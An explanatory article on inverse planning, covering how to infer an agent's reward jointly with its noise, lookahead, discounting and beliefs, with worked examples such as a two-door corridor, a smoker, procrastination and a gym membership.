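# Inferring an agent's reward together with its lookahead, discounting and noise

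## Inferring what an agent wants when its planning is flawed

Inverse planning means inferring what an agent wants from what it does. The agent may be a person, an animal or a computer program. The observer models how the agent turns wants into actions, then uses the model to find the wants that would have produced the observed actions. Machine-learning researchers call nearly the same thing inverse reinforcement learning, and economists have a version called structural estimation of dynamic choice models.

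Most of this work assumes that the agent plans well apart from occasional random slips. But people often make systematic mistakes, such as planning only a few steps ahead, giving too much weight to the present, or acting on false beliefs. An observer who ignores these mistakes will wrongly conclude that the agent wanted the results. The observer can instead infer the agent's wants and planning flaws together from the same actions. How well this works depends mostly on which actions the observer sees.

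### A corridor with two doors

A person stands on square 1 of a corridor of five squares, numbered 0 to 4, with a red door at square 0 and a blue door at square 4. The person moves one square at a time until they reach either door. The squares are the states, and "left" and "right" are the actions. The transitions specify where each action leads from each state (here they are certain; in general they are probabilities). The reward function, R, assigns a number to each state or action according to how much the agent values it. Here, each step has a reward of −1, the blue door has a reward of 10 and the red door has a reward of 4. States, actions, transitions and rewards together make up a Markov decision process, the standard model of choice over time in all the fields concerned.

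The value of an action is the total reward the agent can expect from taking it and then carrying on. From square 1, the red door is one step away, so going left has a value of 4 − 1 = 3. The blue door is three steps away, so going right has a value of 10 − 3 = 7. A policy is the rule, possibly random, that the agent uses to pick an action in each state. The planner is the procedure that turns a reward function into a policy.

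A planner that looks only one step ahead sees a door worth 4 on the left and an empty square on the right, so it goes left. A perfect planner with the same reward function R goes right, because it also sees a larger reward beyond the empty square. An observer who sees only the agent's steps has to infer which of these planners it is watching, or whether the agent has a different reward function that favors red doors.

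### From actions back to rewards

Real behaviour varies, so the model needs some randomness. The usual choice is Boltzmann noise, also known as the softmax or logit rule:

P(a | s) = exp(α Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(α Q(s, a′))

Here Q(s, a) is the value of action a in state s, the sum runs over all actions a′ available in that state, and α is the precision of the agent's choices. At α = 0 every action is equally likely, and as α grows the agent gets closer to always taking the best one. With values of 7 and 3, the agent goes right with probability 0.88 if α = 0.5 and 0.9997 if α = 2. Mistakes that lose more value are less likely, which is much of the rule's appeal.

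Bayes' rule then runs the model in reverse:

P(R | actions) ∝ P(actions | R) × P(R)

The last term is the prior, which is what the observer believes before seeing anything. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the observer computes the right-hand side for every candidate R and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose there are two candidates, equally likely at the start. In the first, the blue door is worth 10 and the red door 4, and in the second these values are swapped. Under the second candidate, going left from square 1 has a value of 9 and going right a value of 7, since someone who sets off the wrong way can turn back and take only two extra steps. With α = 0.5, a first step to the right has probability 0.88 if the person prefers blue and 0.27 if the person prefers red. After that step, the probability that the person prefers blue is 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.27), or 0.77. Two more steps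 to the right, ending at the blue door, raise it to 0.98.

### Mistakes that repeat

Assuming Boltzmann noise leads to wrong inferences about what an agent wants when the agent has a systematic flaw, for two reasons. The model makes the better action more probable whenever α is above 0. It also treats errors as independent, so an error today does not make the same error more likely tomorrow.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit and regretting each cigarette. If the person truly prefers not to smoke, a noise-only model gives smoking a probability below one half on any day, and so below one in a billion for thirty days running. If the person prefers smoking strongly enough to do it with probability 0.98 a day, the probability of thirty days running is more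 than one half. Thirty days of smoking therefore favour "likes smoking" by over 580 million to one, and each further day multiplies those odds by roughly two or more. More data strengthens the wrong conclusion because the person makes the same mistake every time, and the model can represent a repeated mistake only as a preference.

A less extreme case comes from Steinhardt and Evans, in a post on the AI Alignment Forum. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Each day she either works, for a reward of −1, or waits, and the reward for finishing shrinks slightly with every day of delay. A rational agent would do the task on the first day or never. Alice does it on the last day, like many people who care about their papers. The post's noise-only model estimates the amount of noise along with the reward. After six days of waiting, it assigns a very high probability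 to finishing being worth too little to Alice to justify the work. When she finally does the work, the estimated reward rises back to about where it began, because the model can now explain her behavior only as largely random, and random actions carry little information about what she wants. A second model also allows for hyperbolic discounting, in which the weight on future rewards drops steeply over the first short delay and gently after that. This model never assigns a high probability to Alice not caring about the task.

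### Inferring the planner as well

The remedy is to put the planner's flaws among the unknowns:

P(R, planner settings | actions) ∝ P(actions | R, planner settings) × P(R, planner settings)

The planner's settings may include the precision α, the number of steps the agent looks ahead, how it discounts the future, and its beliefs about the world. For each combination of reward and settings, the observer runs the planner forwards to get a policy, multiplies the probabilities that policy gives the observed actions, and weights the product by the prior. The result is the joint posterior, the probability of each combination given the observed actions. To get the probability of each reward alone, the observer sums the joint posterior over the settings.

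A simple version of the smoker example has four combinations of reward and planner, all equally likely at the start. The planner either makes only random errors or also gives in to temptation when a cigarette is within reach.

| The person wants | The planner has | Chance of smoking on a given day | Posterior after 30 days of smoking |
|---|---|---|---|
| to smoke | noise only | 0.98 | 1/3 |
| to smoke | noise and temptation | 0.98 | 1/3 |
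| to quit | noise only | 0.02 | practically 0 |
| to quit | noise and temptation | 0.98 | 1/3 |

The joint model removes the absurd certainty, but it still lowers the probability that the person wants to quit from one half to one third. Another thousand days of smoking would not change that. Statisticians call a quantity identified when unlimited data of the given kind would determine it under the stated assumptions. Daily smoking does not identify what this person wants, but a different kind of action might. Suppose the person throws away a full packet one evening, which a tempted would-be quitter does with probability 0.5 and a contented smoker with probability 0.02. This raises the probability that the person wants to quit from 0.33 to 0.93.

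The inferred reward also depends on the observer's list of possible planners. A flaw missing from the list gets no probability, however much evidence there is for it, but if the list included every conceivable planner, any reward could explain any behaviour.

### Predicting behaviour and learning values

An observer can use the joint posterior to predict what the agent will do next or to learn what the agent values. Prediction is much easier. The observer averages the forecasts of all the combinations, weighting each by its probability. All three surviving rows of the table give a 0.98 chance of smoking tomorrow, so the forecast is 0.98 whichever row is true. But whether to offer the person help with quitting depends on which row is true. Evans and his co-authors also conclude from their smoker example that a model can predict very well and still miss what the person values.

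Long plans make the gap wider. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A model that assumes the person enjoys boring tasks predicts the right action on 99 of the 100 days. A model that includes the real goal could be right every day, but a few small errors about how the work leads to the goal would push its accuracy below 99 per cent. Choosing between the models by accuracy would then favour the wrong account of the person's values. Steinhardt and Evans concede that a closer look at the mechanism behind the person's behaviour might favour the true account, but they are not sure it would, because simple models that ignore the underlying mechanism have sometimes outperformed richer ones, as they did for years in language modelling.

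A reward can fit an agent's behaviour perfectly without capturing what the agent wants. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that if the reward of every action is set to the logarithm of the probability with which the agent takes it, a planner with α = 1 that allows for its own later randomness will reproduce any observed behaviour exactly. For the person in the corridor who prefers blue, a step right from square 1 would get a reward of −0.13, a step left −2.13, and the doors themselves zero. If a barrier then goes up between squares 2 and 3, and the person knows it, they can no longer reach the blue door and will probably settle for the red one, turning left at square 1 with probability 0.73. A planner using the fitted reward will still go right with probability 0.88, because that reward only records the old behaviour.

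Distinguishing what an agent wants from the flaws in its planning matters most to people who intend to act on the inferred reward in changed circumstances. Economists, for example, want to know how an untried tax would affect people's welfare. Some AI safety researchers, most prominently Stuart Russell, have proposed inverse reinforcement learning as a way for machines to learn human values. A machine that treated a smoker's habit as the smoker's wish would supply cigarettes to someone who wants to quit.

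### Three fields, one formula

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) is the usual starting point in machine learning. It defined inverse reinforcement learning as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Ng and Russell also identified the main difficulty, which they called degeneracy, that a large set of reward functions makes the same policy optimal. To choose among these functions, they preferred those under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin.

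Cognitive scientists came to this problem by studying how people understand one another. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) showed volunteers animations of a dot moving through a maze and compared their guesses about its goal with those obtained by applying Bayes' rule to a Boltzmann planner. Their simplest model gives the agent one fixed goal, so it can explain a detour only as noise (a low α). The paper opens with the example of a woman who walks down a street, stops, turns and runs the other way. Under the simplest model her behaviour is just erratic, but the richer models allow her to change her mind or run an errand on the way. In the first experiment, the model with changeable goals matched people's judgements best. The richer models widen the range of goals an agent might have, but they still assume that noise is the only flaw in its planning.

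A few years later, *Bayesian computational models for inferring preferences*, Evans's 2015 doctoral thesis, extended inference to flawed planners. It represented agents with false beliefs and time-inconsistent preferences as short programs that a computer could invert to infer what the agents wanted. Evans and colleagues then inferred rewards, beliefs, discounting and noise jointly, using short stories about a person choosing where to eat.

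Economists had been working on much the same mathematics since the 1980s, under the name of dynamic discrete choice. The survey by Rawat and Rust sets out the correspondence. In the economists' model, every action carries a bonus, drawn afresh each time, which the agent sees and the observer does not. The agent always takes the action with the highest total of value and bonus. If the bonuses follow a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, with scale σ, the choices the observer sees follow the Boltzmann formula exactly, with α = 1/σ. The two fields developed mostly separately, but with some awareness of each other. *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (Russell, 1998) raised the problem for machine learning two years before Russell's paper with Ng, and its references include an article by Rust, one of the founders of the economics literature.

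The same formula can describe an agent that makes random errors or one that receives private bonuses the observer cannot see. Take a single choice between options worth 7 and 3, with α = 0.5. If the randomness is error, the agent takes the worse option 12 per cent of the time and gets 6.52 on average. If it comes from private bonuses that average zero, the agent never errs, and the choice is worth 7.25 to it on average, because the bonuses sometimes make the "worse" option the better one. An observer who sees only these choices cannot tell which reading is right. Researchers using Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning have generally taken the first reading, and economists the second. Both groups otherwise treat the agent as a competent planner, and Rawat and Rust find relatively little work on inferring the rewards of agents who are not.

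## Modelling the planner's noise, lookahead, discounting and beliefs

An observer can run a planner forwards only if it is written out as a formula or a short program. Most planners in this literature are variations on one recursion, in which the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the value of what comes after:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + E[Q(s′, a′)]

Here s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the agent expects to take there, and E averages over both. The recursion stops when the task ends. To build a flawed agent, a modeller can change how it picks actions, how many steps ahead it looks, how it weights later rewards, how it expects to act later, or what it believes about the world.

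### Noise in the agent and in the world

An agent with Boltzmann noise will also make noisy choices in the future, and the modeller has to decide whether the agent expects this. Evans and colleagues assume that it does, and draw a′ from the same Boltzmann rule that governs the agent's real choices. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2025) instead assume that the agent plans as though it will choose perfectly from the next step on, even though its actual choices are noisy.

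Suppose an agent with α = 0.5 can take a sure 6.8 or enter a room where it will choose between 7 and 3. If it foresees its own errors, the room is worth 6.52 and it enters with probability 0.47. If it expects to choose perfectly, the room is worth 7 and the probability is 0.52. If the randomness comes from private bonuses, as economists interpret it, the room is worth 7.25 and the probability is 0.56. These differences can grow when a plan contains many later choices.

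The case for Boltzmann noise is partly convenience. *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, an online book by Evans, Stuhlmüller, Salvatier and Filan (2017), notes that the choice probabilities vary smoothly with the rewards, which some inference methods need, and that psychologists have tested the rule on human choices. The rule also makes serious mistakes rare. In the book's example, a hiker's shortest route to a peak runs along the top of a steep slope, and even a noisy hiker can take it with little risk of stepping off.

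Noise in the world differs from noise in the agent. If muddy ground makes the hiker slip sideways with probability 0.1 at every step, however careful they are, a good planner takes the long way round. The transition probabilities should include this kind of noise, and α should describe only the agent.

### Looking n steps ahead

A planner with lookahead depth n counts the rewards at delays 0 to n and ignores the rest. The recursion then needs a counter t for the delay:

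Q(s, a; t) = R(s, a) + E[Q(s′, a′; t+1)] if t ≤ n, and 0 if t > n

The agent acts on Q(s, a; 0), moves, and resets t to 0, so its horizon moves with it. In the corridor with a red door worth 4 at one end and a blue door worth 10 at the other, an agent with n = 1 that starts on the middle square sees no door and moves at random. If it lands next to the red door, it sees that door and takes it. It therefore ends up at the red door half the time, although it prefers blue and never slips.

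The main argument for a cut-off is that looking further ahead takes a lot of computation. With four actions per state, there are over a million possible action sequences for the next ten steps. A program can save work by storing the values of states it reaches by several routes, but a perfect planner still has to consider states it will never visit. A planner with a cut-off considers only states near its path. It does well when good short-term choices add up to a good long-term result, and badly on tasks like climbing a mountain, which *Modeling Agents* describes as increasingly painful until the summit. A common fix is to add artificial short-term rewards that represent the value of what lies beyond the horizon. Models of game players use a score for each position in this way, and they often replace the fixed depth with a search budget.

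### Weighting later rewards

Instead of dropping distant rewards altogether, the planner can shrink them with a discount function d(t):

Q(s, a; t) = d(t) R(s, a) + E[Q(s′, a′; t+1)]

The cut-off is a special case of discounting, with d(t) = 1 up to delay n and 0 afterwards. Skalse and Abate list it as "bounded planning", next to the exponential function δ^t and the hyperbolic function 1/(1+kt). A modeller can interpret a low weight to mean either that the agent cares less about late rewards or that it has failed to think about them, because the formula is the same in both cases.

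Exponential discounting is the easiest to compute. Each further step of delay multiplies every reward by the same δ, so the planner doesn't have to track the delay and can store one value for each state and action. With other discount functions, it generally needs a separate value for each combination of state, action and delay. In *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions*, Moore, Nofshin and colleagues give this difficulty as the reason machine-learning researchers keep modelling people as exponential discounters despite the behavioural evidence against it. Hyperbolic weights also add up to infinity. A reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 10 to an exponential discounter with δ = 0.9, but has no finite value for a hyperbolic one. Most of Skalse and Abate's results therefore assume a task that is certain to end within a fixed number of steps.

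The evidence for hyperbolic discounting comes from experiments in which people and animals reverse their preferences. Evans and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that weights a reward t days away by 1/(1+t). It prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, since 110/32 is 3.44 and 100/31 is 3.23. On day 30, the agent takes the $100, because $110 a day later is worth $55 to it. An exponential discounter would make the same choice both times, because a thirty-day delay reduces the value of both sums by the same factor.

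Quasi-hyperbolic discounting produces the same reversal with simpler weights, 1 for the present and βδ^t for every later step. It treats only the present as special, since the factor β is the same for all later dates. In *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias*, Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan (2016) defend it with studies in which people see the gap between today and tomorrow as different in kind from the gap between two consecutive future days. They write the bias as a factor above 1 on the present, which equals 1/β in the notation used here.

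The agent changes its mind at different times under the two functions. In the dollar example, the hyperbolic agent starts to prefer the $100 once it is less than nine days away. With β = 0.5 and δ = 1, the quasi-hyperbolic agent still prefers the $110 when the $100 is one day away, and switches only when it can have the $100 immediately.

### What the agent expects of its later self

An agent whose preferences may reverse must assume something about what it will do later, and a discount function alone does not supply that assumption. Skalse and Abate illustrate this with an example. Someone can buy a gym membership (reward −1) or go home (0). After buying, they can exercise (−16) or go home (0). If they exercise, they enjoy the benefits one step later (30). Rewards t steps away are weighted by 1/(1+t), so the first three weights are 1, 1/2 and 1/3.

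At the start, the full plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = +1, which is better than going home. Inside the gym, exercise is immediate and the benefits are one step away, so under the same reward function, carrying on is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, which is worse than going home.

A naive agent assumes that its later selves will weight rewards as it does now. It buys the membership because it expects to exercise, but then goes home instead. A sophisticated agent foresees that it would go home and that buying would only cost it 1, so it never buys. Skalse and Abate add a third type, the resolute agent, which keeps the preferences it had at the start, so it buys the membership and exercises.

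Evans and colleagues obtain the first two types from a single recursion by changing the delay that the agent uses to predict its next choice:

- naive: P(a′ | s′) ∝ exp(α Q(s′, a′; t+1))
- sophisticated: P(a′ | s′) ∝ exp(α Q(s′, a′; 0))

Naive and sophisticated agents both actually choose using delay 0, so only the sophisticated agent predicts its own choices correctly. It still values the consequences of a predicted choice at delay t+1, because it judges them from the present. A resolute agent makes the same predictions as the naive one, but it acts on Q(s, a; t), with t counted from the start of the task.

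The gym example also shows how a cut-off differs from hyperbolic discounting. Suppose an agent counts rewards at delays 0 and 1 at full weight and ignores everything later. At the start, it counts the price of membership and the pain of exercise but not the benefits, so it goes home. If it were placed inside the gym, it would count the benefits too and would exercise. The hyperbolic agent, by contrast, favours exercising in advance but decides against it when the time comes. The table also includes an agent that counts every reward at full weight.

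| Agent | Value of buying | Choice at the start | Value of exercising once inside | Choice inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No discounting | +13 | buys | +14 | exercises |
| Hyperbolic, naive | +1 | buys | −1 | goes home |
| Hyperbolic, sophisticated | −1 | goes home | −1 | goes home |
| Hyperbolic, resolute | +1 | buys | +2 | exercises |
| Cut-off at n = 1 | −1 | goes home | +14 | exercises |

The value of −1 in the last row is for an agent that is naive about its cut-off and expects to go home after buying. A sophisticated agent would know that it was going to exercise. Since it cannot see the benefits from the start, it would count the exercise as a pure loss and value buying at −17. Both agents go home if they choose without noise, but with α = 0.5 the naive one buys with probability 0.38 and the sophisticated one with probability 0.0002.

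### When the types coincide

Skalse and Abate prove that under exponential discounting the naive, sophisticated and resolute agents all behave optimally, and that every optimal agent fits all three definitions. Waiting t steps multiplies the value of every remaining option by δ^t, which leaves their order unchanged, so the agent never wants to abandon its plan. They also cite a result, going back to Strotz in 1955, that no other discount function has this property. A cut-off at a finite n of 1 or more therefore makes an agent inconsistent too, as the gym example shows.

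The theorem concerns agents that choose perfectly. In Evans and colleagues' version, discounting also shrinks the differences in value that the Boltzmann rule acts on. Suppose an agent with α = 0.5 will choose between 7 and 3 at the next step, and gives that step a weight of 0.5. If it is naive, it discounts the values to 3.5 and 1.5, so it expects to pick the better option with probability 0.73. When the choice arrives, it uses the full values and picks the better option with probability 0.88. This mismatch occurs even if the weight comes from exponential discounting, so noisy naive and noisy sophisticated agents can behave differently without any preference reversal.

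Noise can also make a sophisticated agent bolder. In the gym example with α = 0.5, the sophisticated agent buys with probability 0.38 if it ignores its own errors. If it allows for them, the probability rises to 0.47, because it knows it may exercise by mistake, which at the start it would welcome.

Ties complicate this further. If the benefits of exercise were worth 32, the agent inside the gym would be indifferent between exercising and going home. Its earlier self would still prefer that it exercise, because buying is worth +1.67 if exercise follows and −1 if it does not. Whether a sophisticated agent buys then depends on how its later self breaks the tie. Skalse and Abate have the agent choose among tied actions with equal probability, which makes buying worth +0.33. They need such a rule because the same reward function can have several sophisticated policies that give different values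 to the same action.

### Choosing between naive and sophisticated agents

Evans and colleagues show how naive and sophisticated agents differ when temptation lies on the way to a goal. Alice and Beth both prefer a vegetarian café to a doughnut shop, and the shortest route to the café passes the shop. Alice, who is naive, takes the short route, finds the doughnuts more attractive once they are close, and stops there. Beth, who is sophisticated, walks the long way round. If there were no other route, Beth would go past the shop only if the café were good enough for her to resist the doughnuts. Otherwise she would head straight for a second doughnut shop nearer her starting point. The model gives each place one reward on arrival and another a step later, so it can represent food that tempts up close.

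Foresight does not remove the bias, however. Kleinberg and colleagues show this with two examples adapted from the economists O'Donoghue and Rabin. Take β = 0.5 and δ = 1, and suppose writing a report takes 1 unit of effort on Thursday and 1.5 on Friday, the last possible day. On Thursday, Friday's effort feels like 0.75, so naive and sophisticated agents both wait. Now suppose the report can also be written on Saturday, with 2.25 units of effort. The naive agent waits on Thursday because it expects to write the report on Friday. On Friday, Saturday's effort feels like 1.125, which is less than 1.5, so it waits again and writes the report on Saturday. The sophisticated agent foresees on Thursday that if it waits, it will wait again on Friday. Saturday's effort feels like 1.125, which is more than the 1 unit needed now, so it writes the report on Thursday.

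Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a sophisticated agent's cost is at most 1/β times the lowest possible. A naive agent's cost can exceed the lowest possible by a factor that grows exponentially with the size of the task. When the aim is instead to collect rewards, a naive agent always gets at least a fraction β of the best possible total, but a sophisticated one may get an exponentially small fraction of it.

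These results make it risky to fix the agent's type in advance, and everyday behaviour gives evidence of both types. People who keep postponing a task because they believe they will start soon look naive, while those who lock their money into savings plans look sophisticated. A modeller can treat the type as unknown, as Evans and colleagues do, or use a partially naive agent, which knows that it is biased but may be wrong about how much. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, there is a limit to how badly agents can do if they overestimate their bias, but agents that underestimate it can do as badly as fully naive ones.

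Sophistication also weakens the link between reward and effort. Kleinberg and colleagues describe tasks that a sophisticated agent will complete for a certain reward but refuse to begin for a larger one. The larger reward can make the agent's later self willing to take a route that requires more effort, and the present self foresees this and declines to start. An observer who took greater effort as evidence of a greater reward would be wrong about such an agent.

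### False beliefs

All the agents so far know which state they are in. To drop that assumption, the modeller gives the agent a probability p(s) for each possible state s and updates it by Bayes' rule after every observation o:

p(s | o) ∝ p(s) × p(o | s)

The agent then averages the value of each action over the states it thinks possible:

Q(p, a; t) = E[d(t) R(s, a) + Q(p′, a′; t+1)]

Here s is drawn from the agent's current belief p, and p′ is the belief it will hold after its next observation. Evans and colleagues combine this belief model with the naive and sophisticated rules, so an agent can be both misinformed and impatient.

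Suppose a noodle bar is worth 10 to someone if it is open and nothing if it is closed, and a café next door is worth 6. The bar has closed for good, but the person thinks it is open with probability 0.8. They head for the bar because its expected value is 8. On the way they see a dark window, which has probability 0.1 if the bar is open and 0.7 if it is closed. Their probability that the bar is open falls to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.14), or 0.36, and they turn towards the café. Someone who started with a probability of 0.99 would still think the bar was open with probability 0.93 and would keep going. The observer therefore has to infer the person's initial belief too, and needs to know what the person could see.

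False beliefs can explain much odd behaviour without any flaw in planning. *Modeling Agents* discusses a smoker who wants to quit and knows the health effects, a case that discounting or temptation explains better. A false-belief explanation would require him to believe briefly, each time he lights up, that smoking is good for him. But an agent that follows Bayes' rule changes its beliefs only when it observes something, and a craving changes what the smoker wants without giving him evidence about the world.

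### Short-sightedness about learning

An agent may count every future reward and still plan badly because it underestimates how much it will learn. In its chapter on bounded agents, *Modeling Agents* describes an agent that assumes it will stop learning from observations after m steps. When the agent simulates its future, p(o | s) takes its true value at delays below m and is set to 1 from then on, so later observations don't change the simulated agent's beliefs. The simulated agent still tracks its own movements. The real agent never stops learning, so, like the naive discounter, it models its later self incorrectly.

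The book illustrates this with someone looking for a restaurant in a foreign city. Restaurant A has a known quality of 3. Two neighbouring restaurants, D and E, are further away. One has a quality of 5 and the other 0, and the person can tell which is which only by looking through the window. Each step subtracts 0.01 from the total. A perfect planner walks to D and E, looks, and eats at the good one, for a total just below 5. An agent with a small m expects to learn nothing when it gets there, so it values each at 2.5 and settles for A or investigates a closer unknown restaurant.

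Such an agent does much better when it can test any option immediately. In a bandit problem, a player chooses repeatedly among slot machines with unknown payouts, and can learn about any machine by pulling it once. The book reports that an agent with m = 1 performs well on these problems, and cites research in which this kind of short-sighted agent closely matched how people played.

An agent that ignores later rewards also tends to explore too little, but for another reason. With n = 0 (the book calls this a bound of 1, since it counts the present step), the agent sees no point in giving up anything now for information it could use later. In one of the book's simulations, such an agent still earned close to the best machine's average over 100 pulls. It had α = 10, and its random errors led it to try machines it would otherwise have ignored. A modeller therefore has to consider the noise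 when judging the effect of a short horizon.

### A common framework

*Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) puts planners like these into a single framework. A planner takes a problem setting and a list of parameters, which may include the reward function, the discount rate and the agent's beliefs. It returns a probability for every sequence of observations and actions. An inverse planner estimates parameters from observed behaviour. Passing those estimates back through the planner gives a version of the observed behaviour that the chosen parameters can express. The modeller decides which parameters to fix as a standard of good planning and which to estimate.

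Jarrett and colleagues' scheme divides the agent into a rule for turning observations into beliefs and a rule for turning beliefs into actions, either of which may be faulty. The agent therefore need not follow Bayes' rule, whereas Evans and colleagues' agents may start with false beliefs but always update them correctly. In the scheme's main example, the agent maximises reward minus penalties that grow as its decisions, its model of the environment and its belief updates depart from given defaults. The size of each penalty shows how limited the agent is in that respect.

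Their definition of a planner is broad enough to cover hyperbolic discounting and cut-offs, but all the reward-maximising planners they list discount exponentially. To represent preference reversals, a modeller still has to add the delay counter and decide what the agent expects its later self to do.

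## Computing a joint posterior over reward and planner

To compute a joint posterior, the observer lists some values for each unknown quantity and gives every combination, written θ, a prior probability. One θ might be "blue door worth 10, red door worth 4, α = 2, n = 3". The observer then runs the planner for each θ to get the probabilities of the observed actions, multiplies the prior by these probabilities, and rescales the products to add up to 1. Summing the posterior over all quantities except one, such as the reward, gives the marginal of that quantity.

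*Modeling Agents* writes the calculation as one formula:

P(θ | actions) ∝ P(θ) × Π P(a_i | s_i, b_i, θ)

Here Π means "multiply over all steps i", and b_i is what the agent believes at step i. The observer cannot see b_i but can reconstruct it for each θ by starting from the initial belief that θ specifies and updating it on everything the agent has seen. The planner's delay counter does not appear in the formula because these agents make every real choice at delay 0.

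The products become too small for a computer to store when records are long. After 1,100 choices with probability one half each, ordinary arithmetic rounds the product to zero. Programs therefore add the logarithms of the probabilities and convert back at the end.

### One choice and four explanations

Suppose an agent can choose between a reward 1 step away and another 4 steps away, and takes the nearer one. The choice is binding, so the agent's expectations about its later self don't matter. The observer knows that α = 2 and considers four explanations. In the first, the agent values the nearer reward at 4 and the farther one at 2, and doesn't discount. In the other three, the values are 4 and 8, and the agent either looks only three steps ahead, discounts exponentially with δ = 0.7, or discounts hyperbolically with k = 1.

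With hyperbolic discounting, for example, the small reward is worth 4/2 = 2 at the moment of choice and the large one 8/5 = 1.6. Under the Boltzmann rule, the probability of choosing the small reward is 1/(1 + exp(−2 × 0.4)), or 0.69. The table shows the same calculation for each explanation, all with a prior of 0.25.

| Explanation | Small reward now seems worth | Large reward now seems worth | Probability of the observed choice | Posterior |
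|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes the small one more | 4 | 2 | 0.98 | 0.28 |
| Lookahead n = 3 | 4 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| Exponential, δ = 0.7 | 2.80 | 1.92 | 0.85 | 0.24 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 1 | 2.00 | 1.60 | 0.69 | 0.20 |

Observing one choice raises the marginal probability that the agent prefers the small reward only from 0.25 to 0.28. Repeating the choice would hardly help to distinguish a preference for the small reward from a short lookahead, because each repetition changes the odds between them by less than 2 per cent.

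The prior matters much more here than the evidence. Equal weights on the four rows favour the large reward by three to one, because three of the four explanations include it. An observer who sees the same choice but gives each reward function a prior of one half, dividing the large reward's half among the three planners, assigns a probability of 0.54 to the agent preferring the small reward.

The observer learns little from the choice, and how much depends on the noise. Discounting shrinks both values, so the agent is nearly indifferent and the Boltzmann rule predicts more errors. With α = 10, even the hyperbolic agent takes the small reward with probability 0.98, and the posterior stays within half a percentage point of the prior. If the observer doesn't know whether α is 2 or 10, the joint posterior covers eight combinations instead of four. Summing it over the four explanations gives a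 marginal probability of 0.53 for α = 10.

### A larger grid

*Modeling Agents* applies the method to the nine-day procrastination problem from Steinhardt and Evans's post. Doing the work costs 1. The reward arrives one step later and shrinks by 0.1 for each day of waiting. The book's grid has 200 combinations, from eight values for the initial reward (0.5, and the whole numbers from 2 to 8), five for the hyperbolic constant k (0, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4) and five for α (from 0.1 to 1000). All the discounting agents are naive.

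Without noise there are only 40, and they are simple enough to work out by hand. Take k = 2 and a reward of 4. On the first day, working now is worth −1 + 4/3 = 0.33, and working tomorrow seems worth −1/3 + 3.9/5 = 0.45, so the agent waits. The comparison favours waiting every day until the ninth, when the agent can no longer put the work off. Working is then worth −1 + 3.2/3 = 0.07, which is better than not working, so the agent works. The table gives the rewards that lead to each pattern of behaviour.

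| k | Works on day one | Works on day nine | Never works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 to 8 | none | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 to 8 | none | 0.5 |
| 1 | 3 to 8 | none | 0.5, 2 |
| 2 | 5 to 8 | 4 | 0.5, 2, 3 |
| 4 | none | 6, 7, 8 | 0.5 to 5 |

Once the agent waits on the first day, the observer can discard every combination in the "day one" column. Sixteen equally probable combinations remain, and four of them lead to work on the last day, so the observer predicts that the agent will finish with probability 4/16, or 0.25. The book's full calculation, which includes noise in the grid, gives around 0.2 when two days are left. The noise-only model, with k fixed at 0, gives 0.005.

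When the agent works on day nine, only four combinations remain, and their average reward is 6.25, up from 3.0 the day before. The joint posterior also captures how k and the reward depend on each other, which the marginals omit. The marginals allow k to be 2 and the reward to be 8, but the joint posterior rules out that pair because such an agent would have worked on day one. If k is 2, the reward must be 4, and if k is 4, the reward must be at least 6. Learning the agent's k from another source would therefore also reveal a lot about the reward.

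The spacing of the grid also affects the posterior. With k = 1.5, an agent procrastinates until the last day if its reward is between 3.3 and 3.8. The book's grid has no reward values in that range, so the noise-free version gives this explanation zero probability. With noise in the model, neighbouring values can receive some of the probability this explanation would have had.

### Promises, risks and unexplored options

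The same comparison, between a model that assumes good planning and a wider one that includes it as a special case, works for other flaws. Evans and colleagues tried several in a 2015 workshop paper, *Learning the Preferences of Bounded Agents*. In one example, a person can promise to comment on a friend's paper, which is due in eight days. Keeping the promise takes one day of tedious work (−1) and then brings a reward R every day until the deadline. After promising, the person incurs a tiny penalty each day until the work is done. The person promises at once and then never does the work.

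A perfect planner would never break its promise. It would promise and do the work if R were above about 0.17, and otherwise would not promise. A naive hyperbolic discounter with k = 1 promises if R is above about 0.38, because it expects to do the work soon, but once the work is immediate, it keeps postponing if R is below about 1. Both of the paper's models infer a low R from the broken promise, but the model that allows discounting infers a higher R than the other, since a high k can explain part of the failure. The model that assumes good planning also has to infer a lot of noise to explain the promise.

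In another example, a hiker climbs the taller and more spectacular of two peaks despite a small, known risk of disaster. A hiker who weighs the risk exactly must value the view very highly. But the hiker may judge the climb by imagining a few possible outcomes. If the risk is 1 per cent and the hiker imagines ten outcomes, there is about a 90 per cent chance that none is a disaster. Evans and colleagues treat the number of imagined outcomes as unknown and infer it together with the value of the peak.

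The 2015 paper also covers agents that ignore rewards beyond a horizon, and agents that ignore what they will learn later. *Modeling Agents* works through an example of the first type with two slot machines. One always gives chocolate, and the other gives either champagne every time or nothing every time. The agent thinks the probability of champagne is 0.3. Champagne is worth 20 to the agent, which chooses the chocolate machine, and the observer wants to infer what chocolate is worth to it.

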